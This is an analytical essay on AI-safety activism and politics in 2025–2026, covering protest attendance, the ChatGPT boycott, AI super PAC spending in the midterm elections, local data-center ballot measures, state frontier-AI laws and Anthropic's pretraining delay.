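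That benefit depends on people being able to tell the groups apart. Friends of the Earth had been well known for decades, but few people could say how PauseAI, which holds legal marches, differs from Stop AI, which has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. In November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors because of an alleged threat from someone formerly associated with Stop AI. Stop AI said it was committed to nonviolence, but a newspaper reader could easily have blamed AI protesters in general.

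### The record of AI protests

Protests against AI companies have grown, but from very small beginnings:

| Date | Protest | People | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | PauseAI outside Google DeepMind, London | About 60 | 60 UK lawmakers later signed a letter making the same complaint |
| September 2025 | Hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind | 3 | Neither company met the demands |
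| September 17, 2026 | Rally outside Dreamforce, San Francisco | About 24 | None known |
| November 21, 2026 | PauseAI march, London | About 1,000 | None known |
| December 5, 2026 | March Against the Machines, London | Hundreds | None known |

The first protest has the clearest connection to anything a politician did. Outside DeepMind, PauseAI accused Google of breaking a promise to publish safety information when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two months later, 60 UK lawmakers signed a PauseAI letter making the same accusation, and Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. PauseAI's direct contact with lawmakers probably did more to win those signatures than the protest.

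Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike for 30 days outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, demanding that the company stop developing advanced AI. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet held shorter hunger strikes outside DeepMind. They wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say that DeepMind would stop building frontier models if the other companies did. In January 2026, an interviewer at Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if everyone else joined, and he said he thought so. This was close to what Trazzi and Sheremet had wanted, but it came months after their strikes and didn't commit DeepMind to anything.

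The largest AI marches have been in London. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that PauseAI called its November march its biggest yet, with around 1,000 people. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* gives a similar figure, while Anadolu Agency's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reports hundreds. The march made the news in Venezuela and Turkey, but there is no sign yet that it changed any decision in Downing Street.

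PauseAI's record attendance has more than tripled since February, when it was about 300. At that rate, it would take almost three more years to reach 100,000. Growth could easily be slower, because Coxon's resignation and the summer's security incidents probably drew many of the people who came in the autumn. American turnout is less consistent. Torrez reported only two dozen people at the Dreamforce rally nine days after Coxon's post. The nationwide protest in October, where KQED says protesters called on Congress for more thoughtful regulation, had much broader backing.

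### One more person at a small march and a large one

The Tea Party and Women's March studies suggest that an extra person at a large protest adds three to 12 votes, if the protest belongs to a national movement and its supporters know whom to vote for. In an evenly split House district, where one vote has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of changing the winner, three extra votes would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance. But the Tea Party's supporters nearly all voted Republican. If AI marchers win over equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and don't endorse a candidate, the extra votes may cancel out.

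Gethin and Pons's results imply a much lower figure for a typical large march. If AI protests have a 1 in 5 chance of working like the Tea Party's and otherwise do nothing, the expected gain from an extra marcher is about 2.4 votes instead of 12.

None of these studies can say much about a rally of two dozen people, where one more person barely affects what a journalist writes or what a politician thinks. The best reason to go is that the movement might grow. In the Tea Party data, an extra protester in 2009 led to about 0.8 of an extra protester in 2010. If the same thing happened every year, one extra person at the first rally would lead to fewer than four extra appearances at all later rallies combined, which would hardly matter. (The ratio could be higher for AI, since Tea Party attendance was falling by 2010 and PauseAI's is rising.)

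The extra organizers probably matter more. If one newcomer in 11 becomes an organizer, and each organizer brings 50 people to later protests, a newcomer adds four to five people on average through organizing alone. One person who offers to run the mailing list could have more effect than everyone else at a small protest, because someone who attends once and never contacts the group again has probably changed very little.

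### When companies give in to boycotts

Boycotters pressure a company directly instead of waiting for a legislature to act. Brayden King studied boycotts of US companies from 1990 to 2005 in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008). Companies were more likely to give in when a boycott got a lot of media attention and when their sales or reputation had already been declining.

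Boycotts that get media attention don't always reduce sales. In 2020, many people called for a boycott of Goya Foods after its chief executive praised President Trump. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* found that Goya's sales rose by 22% as Trump's supporters bought more, and that the increase disappeared within three weeks. Bud Light, however, lost roughly a quarter of its US sales after conservatives boycotted it in 2023, partly because drinkers could easily switch to another light beer.

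Switching from ChatGPT to a rival chatbot is easy, which should help QuitGPT, the campaign to cancel ChatGPT. QuitGPT asks people to give up one product, and its team thinks the most effective boycotts are narrow and easy, according to Resist and Unsubscribe, a broader campaign against technology companies. Božović (2026) explains the steps in *How to cancel your ChatGPT subscription (and why you might want to)*.

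### The campaign to cancel ChatGPT

QuitGPT's main complaint is political. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to a super PAC supporting Trump and another $25 million to Leading the Future, which opposes strict AI regulation. By June 2026, QuitGPT claimed that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT. *Bleeding the Future*, a QuitGPT web page, now says the boycott inspired "millions" to delete ChatGPT.

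People who sign a pledge don't always follow through. In TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* (2026), the head of a survey firm says everyone who claims to be against AI is using it. That is an exaggeration, but many of the 700,000 may never have cancelled, and others may not have been paying.

Independent data show one sharp reaction, to OpenAI's agreement at the end of February 2026 to supply AI to the Pentagon for classified work. Anthropic had just refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The app-tracking firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app nearly quadrupled the day after OpenAI's agreement. Within days, OpenAI added a ban on deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans to the contract, and Sam Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

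This is the best evidence that users have influenced OpenAI, and it fits King's finding that bad publicity matters. But some OpenAI employees had objected too, and the company gave up little by changing the contract. The change concerned surveillance, so it did nothing to make more capable models safer.

The boycott put little of OpenAI's revenue at risk. The company's annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, and a standard ChatGPT subscription costs $20 a month, or $240 a year. One person cancelling for a year reduces that revenue by about 1 part in 83 million, or less if revenue has grown since. If all 700,000 people who pledged had been paying for a standard subscription and had cancelled for a year, OpenAI would have lost $168 million, or 0.8%. But in February, only about one in 18 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users had a paid subscription. If the same was true of the people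 who pledged, the loss would have been about $9 million, or 0.05%.

Deleting a free account may save OpenAI money in the short run, since each answer costs money to produce. But it also makes the company look less popular, which matters more when it wants to attract investors. Caswell (2026) notes in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* that the boycott was gaining attention as OpenAI considered selling shares to the public.

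Someone who cancels ChatGPT and subscribes to Claude or Gemini moves $240 a year from one frontier developer to another. This helps AI safety only if the new company is more careful, or if OpenAI becomes more careful to win customers back. Most of the publicity is about Trump, so OpenAI would find it hard to know that a customer left over safety, and it helps to give that reason when cancelling.

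QuitGPT's organizers have since turned to the elections. With more than 50 other groups, they ask politicians to pledge to reject support from Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs can't give money to candidates but can spend unlimited amounts on elections, so a candidate who takes the pledge can condemn the group's advertisements but not stop them.

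## What the 2026 US elections and local data center votes showed

The elections of November 3, 2026 gave politicians more evidence about AI and voters than any march or boycott had. Rival AI groups spent tens of millions of dollars on congressional races, and voters decided 41 local measures on data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) called the midterms the first test of voter sentiment on the AI race. But Democrats won nearly everywhere, for many reasons, so it is hard to tell how many votes the issue of AI changed.

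### What each side spent

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) describes the groups that spent the most. Leading the Future, the industry's main network, wants light regulation and federal preemption of state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Public First wants binding rules for frontier developers, and Anthropic has given $40 million to its nonprofit arm. Each network supports candidates from both parties.

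Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, focus on defeating candidates they consider too close to the industry. Tech workers and teachers' unions fund Guardrails Alliance, and a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helps lead Tomorrow Together.

Published totals for AI spending range from about $50 million to $250 million, mostly because they cover different dates and groups:

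| Published in 2026 | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| June 26 | Over $50 million | AI super PACs' spending up to then |
| October 29 | $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only |
| November 4 | $79 million | AI super PACs, whole election cycle |
| November 4 | $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together |
| November 6 | $72.3 million | AI super PACs' independent expenditures |

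The $250 million figure comes from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes about $170 million of it to crypto. That leaves about $80 million for AI, which is consistent with the $79 million in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

The $72.3 million total in Gage's guide is lower even though it is two days newer, so the two trackers must count different things. Gage uses a tracker from the publication Transformer, which takes its data from Federal Election Commission filings, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*. Gage's total covers only independent expenditures, meaning money spent for or against a candidate without coordinating with a campaign. Groups that want more regulation outspent the industry's side by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, at least in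 the spending that groups must report.

Money raised can also be confused with money spent. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Leading the Future and its affiliates said in April they had raised more than $140 million. That is five times what the whole industry side had spent on independent expenditures by the election, and the network had a little over $20 million left. Some of the rest may have gone to state races, overheads and advertising that didn't name a candidate, or may have been pledges.

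Published totals can differ even for a single race. Figures for Leading the Future's support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina, range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million.

### Party predicted the winners better than AI money did

The AI super PAC Leading the Future lost its biggest general election bet in South Carolina, where the Democrat Annie Andrews beat Graham, whom she had nicknamed "Data Center Darline". Republicans it backed in Montana and North Carolina also lost. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

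Public First's own Republicans did almost as badly. Leaving out Leading the Future's safe seats, the races that Gage names split like this:

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 won | 0 of 3 won |
| Public First | 4 of 4 won | 1 of 5 won |

The candidates' parties alone would have correctly predicted 12 of these 13 results, and network backing alone would have been a much weaker predictor. In Florida's 25th district, where the two networks backed opposing candidates, Democrat Jared Moskowitz, backed by the industry network, beat Republican Scott Singer, backed by Public First.

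The record of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together looks better, since all 11 of their general-election targets lost. However, that count includes Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups targeted him. Nine of the ten people targeted were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. If each of the nine had an 80% chance of losing anyway, and the races were independent, all nine would lose about one time in seven. The true chance is higher because a national swing hurts them all at once. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles, is a Democrat, so a Democratic wave can't explain his defeat, but one race is weak evidence of the groups' influence.

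*Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (Newsweek, 2026) reported an early count in which 13 of 15 defeated House Republicans had records favoring rapid AI adoption. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the surviving Republicans had the same record. If 80% of all House Republicans did, about 12 of the 15 would be expected to have it even if it had no effect on their races.

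There is also some evidence that campaigning against data centers didn't help. *It was a data center election after all* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, notes that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertisements tended to do worse than other Democrats. The article suggests that Republicans had turned against data centers too, which left Democrats with nothing to attack. Democrats in harder races may also have been more willing to try a new subject.

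### How 56% and 1% can both be right

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. A week later, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said AI came last among the issues driving people's votes, at 1% (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

The two results probably differ because the questions did. A voter can call prices, health care, Trump and data centers all major factors, but can name only one main reason for voting. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important one. In an October NBC poll, 3% of voters named AI data centers as the country's most important issue.

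The smaller numbers are a better guide to how many votes AI changed. CBS found that most Republicans opposed having a data center built in their community, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Most of them didn't consider the issue a reason to switch sides, even though they had called it important.

Suppose AI drove the votes of 1% of the 300,000 voters in a House district, or 3,000 people. If a third of them switched candidates because of it, all in the same direction, the margin would change by 2,000 votes, or two-thirds of a percentage point. An effect of that size could decide a contest as close as Mississippi's Senate race, which Scott Colom won by 0.6 points, but it couldn't have produced the national result.

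AI could also have influenced votes through other issues. Reason points out that voters' main worry about data centers is electricity prices, and the cost of living was the most common top concern in NBC's October poll. Someone angry about a $300 electricity bill may blame a nearby data center and still tell a pollster that their vote was about prices.

NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports a poll for Climate Power, an advocacy group with a stake in the result, that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among voters in battleground races. The poll doesn't show that the issue won voters over, because those who had already decided to vote Democratic would tend to prefer Democrats on data centers too.

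### What would isolate the effect of AI

A better test would compare politicians from the same party. Researchers could check whether Republican incumbents who favored the AI industry lost more ground than those who didn't, among districts that voted similarly in 2024. Newsweek has already scored every member of Congress on AI. The comparison would still need to account for other differences, such as how closely each member was tied to Trump.

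Interviewing the same voters in spring and again in November would also help. If people who were worried about AI in spring later moved toward candidates who wanted to regulate it, and similar people who weren't worried didn't, AI would be a plausible cause. Interviewing voters only in November can't rule out that they adopted their candidate's views, as Lenz found they did on Social Security.

The best test would be an experiment in which a super PAC sent leaflets about AI to randomly chosen precincts and leaflets about another issue to the rest, then compared the results. If the change in the vote from one election to the next normally varies by about 3 points between precincts, an experiment with 100 precincts in each group would have a standard error of about 0.4 points, too large to reliably detect an effect of two-thirds of a point. With 500 in each group, the standard error would be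 about 0.2 points, which is small enough. The AI super PACs could have afforded this several times over.

It would also have to use advertisements about AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI-funded groups in Texas were running advertisements that didn't mention AI. If such an advertisement works, it shows that money can win votes, but not what voters think of AI.

### Alex Bores and the other primaries

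Primaries remove the problem of the Democratic wave, because all the candidates usually belong to one party. The most expensive test was the June primary in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, came second to Micah Lasher, another Democratic legislator, who won with 39% of the vote. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, was a distant third.

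*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that super PACs favoring AI safety spent $19 million supporting Bores, while Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a lower total of $21.3 million for the two main networks, probably because it leaves out allied groups. By either count, the race took up a large share of all AI spending in the primaries.

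Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost, but its spending may not have caused the loss. Lasher was already the favorite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help him. Bores also had more than twice as much AI money supporting him as opposing him, so his loss is poor evidence that AI money can win a primary.

The result changed little for AI policy, since Lasher also campaigned on AI safety and promised much the same rules as Bores. A voter who cared only about AI had little reason to prefer either, though Bores might have put more time into the subject, which could matter in a Congress with few AI specialists. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted them to see that writing AI laws is dangerous. Politicians also saw Lasher announce on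 election night that he wouldn't take his cues from either AI company.

Elsewhere, AI groups mostly backed candidates who were likely to win, so their success rate is weak evidence of influence. According to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported won their primaries, and two had yet to face voters. In Texas, the network's Republican arm spent $747,550 on one candidate and $511,025 on another, and both won outright majorities. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* concludes that their races were never close. The network also spent $509,067 supporting Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who won her primary by five points and then lost in November.

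The more plausible cases of influence are on the safety side. Manny Rutinel won a Democratic primary in Colorado with $977,000 of support from a super PAC focused on AI regulation, then unseated a Republican. Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's AI safety bills, won a House seat with Public First's support. His record shows that a politician can lead on AI regulation and win higher office despite the industry's opposition, though he was a prominent state senator before AI super PACs existed.

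By the autumn, the AI networks had become more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

### Forty local votes against data centers and one for

Local ballots gave a much clearer result. Voters sided with limiting data centers on 40 of the 41 measures across ten states. In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, Bonatesta (2026) counts 27 measures that passed because voters wanted to limit data centers or express opposition to them, and 13 that failed because they would have favored data centers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects.

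The successful measures ranged from complete bans to statements with no legal force:

| Type of measure that passed | Number |
|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 |
| Partial ban, such as on large sites only | 12 |
| Six-month halt | 3 |
| Zoning rules | 2 |
| Voter approval for certain projects | 2 |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 |
| Non-binding opposition | 2 |

Seven of the 13 failed measures were also non-binding, so 32 of the 41 had legal force. Ohio had 21 measures. They were in 18 communities, according to Power Clean Future Ohio's *Ohio Communities Rebuke Data Centers on Election Day*, because the city of Wilmington voted on four separate pieces of land.

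Residents are most likely to force a vote where opposition is strong, so 40 out of 41 overstates opposition in a typical town. But opposition is also common in surveys. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey in which 65% of Americans opposed building data centers in their communities, including 52% of Republicans. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said at the same Newsweek event as Buchanan that Democratic and Republican areas voted almost the same way on these measures.

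### One volunteer in a town of 12,700

Wilmington, the seat of Clinton County, has about 12,700 residents. City leaders asked voters to rezone four pieces of land to allow data centers. The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio* reports that roughly 80% of voters rejected all four. If about 4,500 people voted, the margin was around 2,700 votes.

No single ballot came close to deciding that. By the same formula as for a House race, a voter in a town this size who expected an even result, give or take 10 points, would have put the chance of casting the deciding vote at about 1 in 2,250. A voter who correctly expected 80% opposition would have put it at 1 in 200,000, which is lower than the 1 in 30,000 in an even House race.

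A volunteer who brings 50 more neighbors to the polls adds about 1% to the turnout in a town with 4,500 voters, 67 times the percentage those 50 would add in a House district with 300,000. Where officials don't offer residents a vote, a few volunteers can often force one. Ohio law generally lets residents of a city or village propose an ordinance if they collect valid signatures equal to 10% of the local vote in the last election for governor, or 450 signatures in a town where 4,500 people voted in that race.

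A signature requirement is one of the few thresholds in politics whose position everyone knows in advance. Amending Ohio's constitution takes signatures equal to 10% of the statewide vote for governor, or 450,000 if 4.5 million people voted. Suppose that in each campaign the other volunteers expect to collect exactly enough, give or take 10%, and one more volunteer then adds 50:

| | Town ordinance | State amendment |
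|---|---|---|
| Signatures needed | 450 | 450,000 |
| Chance of qualifying without the extra volunteer | 50% | 50% |
| Chance with the extra volunteer | 87% | 50.04% |

The extra volunteer does more than 800 times as much for the town's campaign as for the state's, but the state amendment would cover many more places. *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (Kasler, 2026) reports that a campaign is already planning such an amendment for 2027, and that high turnout in November raised the number of signatures it needs.

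Volunteers had no comparable chance to affect the national race that mattered most to AI companies. Someone who knocked on doors for Andrews in South Carolina was competing with millions of dollars of advertising and a national swing.

### How much construction local opposition has stopped

The best-known national figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, which compiles them from news reports, local government records and other public sources. According to its first report, in 2025, local opposition had blocked $18 billion of US data center projects and delayed $46 billion more. Data Center Watch then counted another $98 billion blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025 alone.

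Those figures are well over a year old and predate most of the backlash. The dollar values come from the companies' own announcements, and companies may announce more projects than they intend to build. A project can also be late because it is waiting for electricity or finance. A six-month delay is a much smaller loss than a cancellation, so adding delayed and cancelled projects together makes local opposition look more powerful than it is.

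By election day, Ohio had 125 local moratoriums, or temporary bans, on data centers, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*. Many of these probably cover places where nobody had proposed a data center. The bans also don't affect the more than 200 data centers already running in Ohio.

A company that loses one site can usually look for another. If Wilmington was one of five suitable places for a project, losing it might cost the developer a few months. Losing all five would cost much more, and so would a ban across the whole state. Local votes therefore have the most effect on total construction when many towns act together or when a state copies them. (Whether slower construction would make AI any safer is a separate question.)

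### Whether these votes were about AI safety

Most voters who opposed data centers had reasons other than AI safety. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists water, electricity, land and noise, and *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds local control. In the August survey, when researchers asked opponents to explain their reasons in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment and 15% mentioned their quality of life.

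Other feelings about AI may have contributed. People in Buchanan's focus groups called data centers "soulless" and wondered whether they would increase surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, thought voters were angry about losing control of a world that was changing too fast. That anger is closer to the concerns of AI safety campaigners than complaints about noise are, but it is still very different from wanting companies to test their models.

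Politicians can therefore satisfy most of these voters without making AI any safer. They could require companies to pay for their own power plants, keep data centers away from houses and recycle the cooling water. These rules would not require a frontier developer to change a model or delay its release.

The votes did, however, make it politically riskier to side with the industry. Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, governors from different parties, both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Shapiro won and Abbott lost. The Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all promised to be tough on data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Those promises could affect what they do in office even if they didn't decide the elections.

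This could extend from data centers to AI safety. When Buchanan's firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies alongside health insurers and drug companies. A lawmaker who no longer wants the industry's support has less to lose by voting for a safety bill, and the industry's money looks less threatening after the November elections. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

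Linking AI safety to data centers could also make it more partisan. In Newsweek's scores, Republicans and Democrats in Congress differ sharply on data centers but are close on AI safety. If Republicans come to see every AI bill as part of a Democratic campaign against data centers, it will be harder to find the votes to override a presidential veto. Campaigners who want those votes have a reason to keep the two issues separate, even though data centers draw bigger crowds.

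## Would the policies that citizens can win make AI safer?

Congress has not passed a general AI safety law, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating frontier AI developers. These state laws are the best guide to what a campaign can currently win. Skeptics think such laws do little to prevent a catastrophe, and some think public pressure could make one more likely.

### What three state laws require

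California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who report serious dangers. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

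New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with over $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

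The fines are small for companies of this size. OpenAI's revenue passed $20 billion a year in 2025, and at that rate it takes in $1 million in under half an hour. Bad publicity would probably worry the company more than a fine.

There is little evidence so far that these laws have changed what developers do. The New York and Illinois laws aren't in force yet. SB 53 is, but Anthropic and OpenAI had been publishing safety frameworks since 2023, so for them it mostly made a voluntary practice mandatory. That could matter if a company later wants to drop its framework.

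The clearest changes in how AI companies behave came this autumn, when OpenAI shelved a model that did badly in alignment tests and Anthropic delayed training its next model. Both companies cited their own standards, not state law. SB 53 may have helped, since it requires companies to publish their standards and they have more to lose by breaking published ones, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

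*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) lists three requirements for safe development: learning to build more capable AI safely, judging how risky it is, and holding it back when necessary. The state laws mostly help with judging risk. If an audit finds a model dangerous, somebody still has to stop the company from using it.

### Why pressure may produce weak laws

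The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to pursue a shared interest because each member gets the benefit whether or not they help. A law that prevents a catastrophe also protects people who didn't campaign for it, so people are tempted to leave the work to others. Small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily.

Suppose a strict law would cost five developers $1 billion each and be worth $75 to each of 267 million American adults. The public would gain about $20 billion and the companies would lose $5 billion. But each company could justify spending millions on lobbyists, while few people would give up a day to lobby for $75.

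Olson thought that even selfless people wouldn't contribute to a very large group, because one person's contribution makes no perceptible difference. The expected-value case for voting rebuts this part of his argument, but companies still have an advantage in organizing.

That advantage is greatest when the public stops watching. Many voters may notice that a bill has passed, but few follow the bargaining over definitions and fines. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to drop the ban and cut the fines by 90%. The weaker law still met the demands of anyone who had asked only for AI regulation.

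In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues against mass campaigning on the grounds that useful safety policies change as the technology does, while a movement commits its members to fixed demands. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around rules for models trained with 10^25 operations, would now be committed to an unworkable demand. SB 53's threshold could become outdated in the same way if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power.

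Road safety campaigners could count deaths to judge when to move on from seat belts to speed limits. An AI safety movement can't tell in the same way when its demands have stopped helping, because nobody can observe whether the risk of extinction is falling. It might even mistake a setback for progress. For example, if a company stops releasing its most advanced models and uses them only internally, the public sees fewer dangerous products, but outsiders find it harder to check what the company is doing.

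Leicht also worries about credibility, and attributes the 99 to 1 Senate vote against preemption to senators' belief that the opposition was genuine. If wealthy funders had organized the callers, preemption's supporters could have dismissed them all, including those who would have called anyway. Critics have since accused wealthy funders of organizing the warnings of autumn 2026.

In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht (2026) predicted early in the year that Congress would do little on AI before the midterms and that Alex Bores would probably lose his primary. Both predictions were right, which is a reason to take the next one seriously. Leicht expects the new Congress to feel it has to pass something, and fears it could accept broad preemption of state AI laws in exchange for a few narrow rules on current harms. That could leave the public with less protection than state laws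 give it now. From about late 2027, presidential candidates will want to campaign on AI, which gives them a reason to block any compromise that would settle the issue.

### What campaigners reply

Policies that insiders win without public support are easy to reverse. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* points out that President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and that the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its AI Act. Safety advocates had helped shape both, mostly from the inside. Private efforts to persuade politicians can also stall. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI at a conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support.

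*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* argues that an anti-AI movement is coming whether or not safety advocates join it, so they should try to steer it. Leicht agrees in the comments that the movement is coming but doubts that anyone can steer it precisely enough. Safety advocates might be able to make a pause popular but not international.

Events since then partly support both sides. Most opponents of data centers cared about water, electricity and land, as Leicht would expect. But the Senate draft in September would have let the government block unsafe models, which goes far beyond what anger about electricity bills would produce.

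Staying quiet has risks too. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* discusses a violent attack that some opponents of AI celebrated. It suggests that such violence may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn anger into political action. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, accepts that a movement could backfire but thinks having none is more dangerous. When a critic questioned whether environmentalism had done more good than harm, Miller cited the abolitionists and the suffragettes in response.

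These historical comparisons don't settle the question, because people can choose whichever movement suits their argument. Leicht's advice on what to ask for is more useful. He favors narrow groups such as Encode, which combined youth advocacy with campaigning against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and wants to add safety measures to bills that voters already like. For example, a child safety bill could require testing AI models for deception and flattery instead of requiring age checks. A parent can ask for these tests without knowing much about AI, and they might also catch problems in more dangerous systems.

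### When slowing one company helps another

A law can make a developer more careful and still raise the total risk. Suppose a careful company has a 60% chance of being the first to build an AI that could cause a catastrophe, and its AI would have a 5% chance of causing one. A careless rival has a 40% chance of being first, and its AI would have a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk of catastrophe is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 15%, or 9%.

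Now suppose a law applies only to the careful company. It cuts the risk from that company's AI to 4%, but it also slows the company down, leaving it with a 40% chance of being first. The total risk rises to 0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 15%, or 10.6%. If the law applied to both companies and cut the risk from each one's AI by a percentage point without changing their chances of being first, the total would fall to 8%.

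A developer probably couldn't escape these laws by moving to another state if it still wanted customers in California and New York. Competition from China is a bigger problem. Anthropic's Dario Amodei writes that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). A year's slowdown in the US alone could use up that lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues against stopping development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

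Leicht adds that a pause could ruin the finances of today's AI companies without ending the demand for advanced AI. Other developers might then try to build it using methods that are harder to monitor.

*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replies that it hardly matters who wins a race that will probably end in extinction. People who accept this argument are less worried about displacement. If each company's AI in the example had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk would be 50% whichever company came first, and any delay that gave researchers time to lower it would help.

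Some proposals also try to slow AI development in other countries. A commenter on the same essay notes that Bernie Sanders's bill for a data center moratorium would ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without comparable safeguards. The ban would be more effective against countries that can't make such chips themselves.

Even people who agree that AI is very dangerous disagree about what to ask of AI companies. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a debate between advocates who want developers to stop advancing AI and advocates who want the most responsible developers to stay ahead. A citizen who joins the first group may campaign to shut down a company that the second group wants to stay ahead.

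### How six weeks became two or three days

Amodei announced on November 30, 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a language model, when it learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

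The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, added the delay to its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The effect is so small because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving algorithms and running experiments with the models they already have. The training run that starts in January can then use what they learn. The company mainly loses the extra help the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks.

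A simplified calculation shows how this works. If researchers with the new model work s times as fast as with the old one, waiting w days for it delays their progress by

w × (1 − 1/s)

If the new model makes research 6% faster, s is 1.06, and waiting 42 days delays research by about 2.4 days. (The 6% is an illustrative figure, not one from the AI Futures model.) If the new model made research twice as fast, the same wait would delay it by 21 days.

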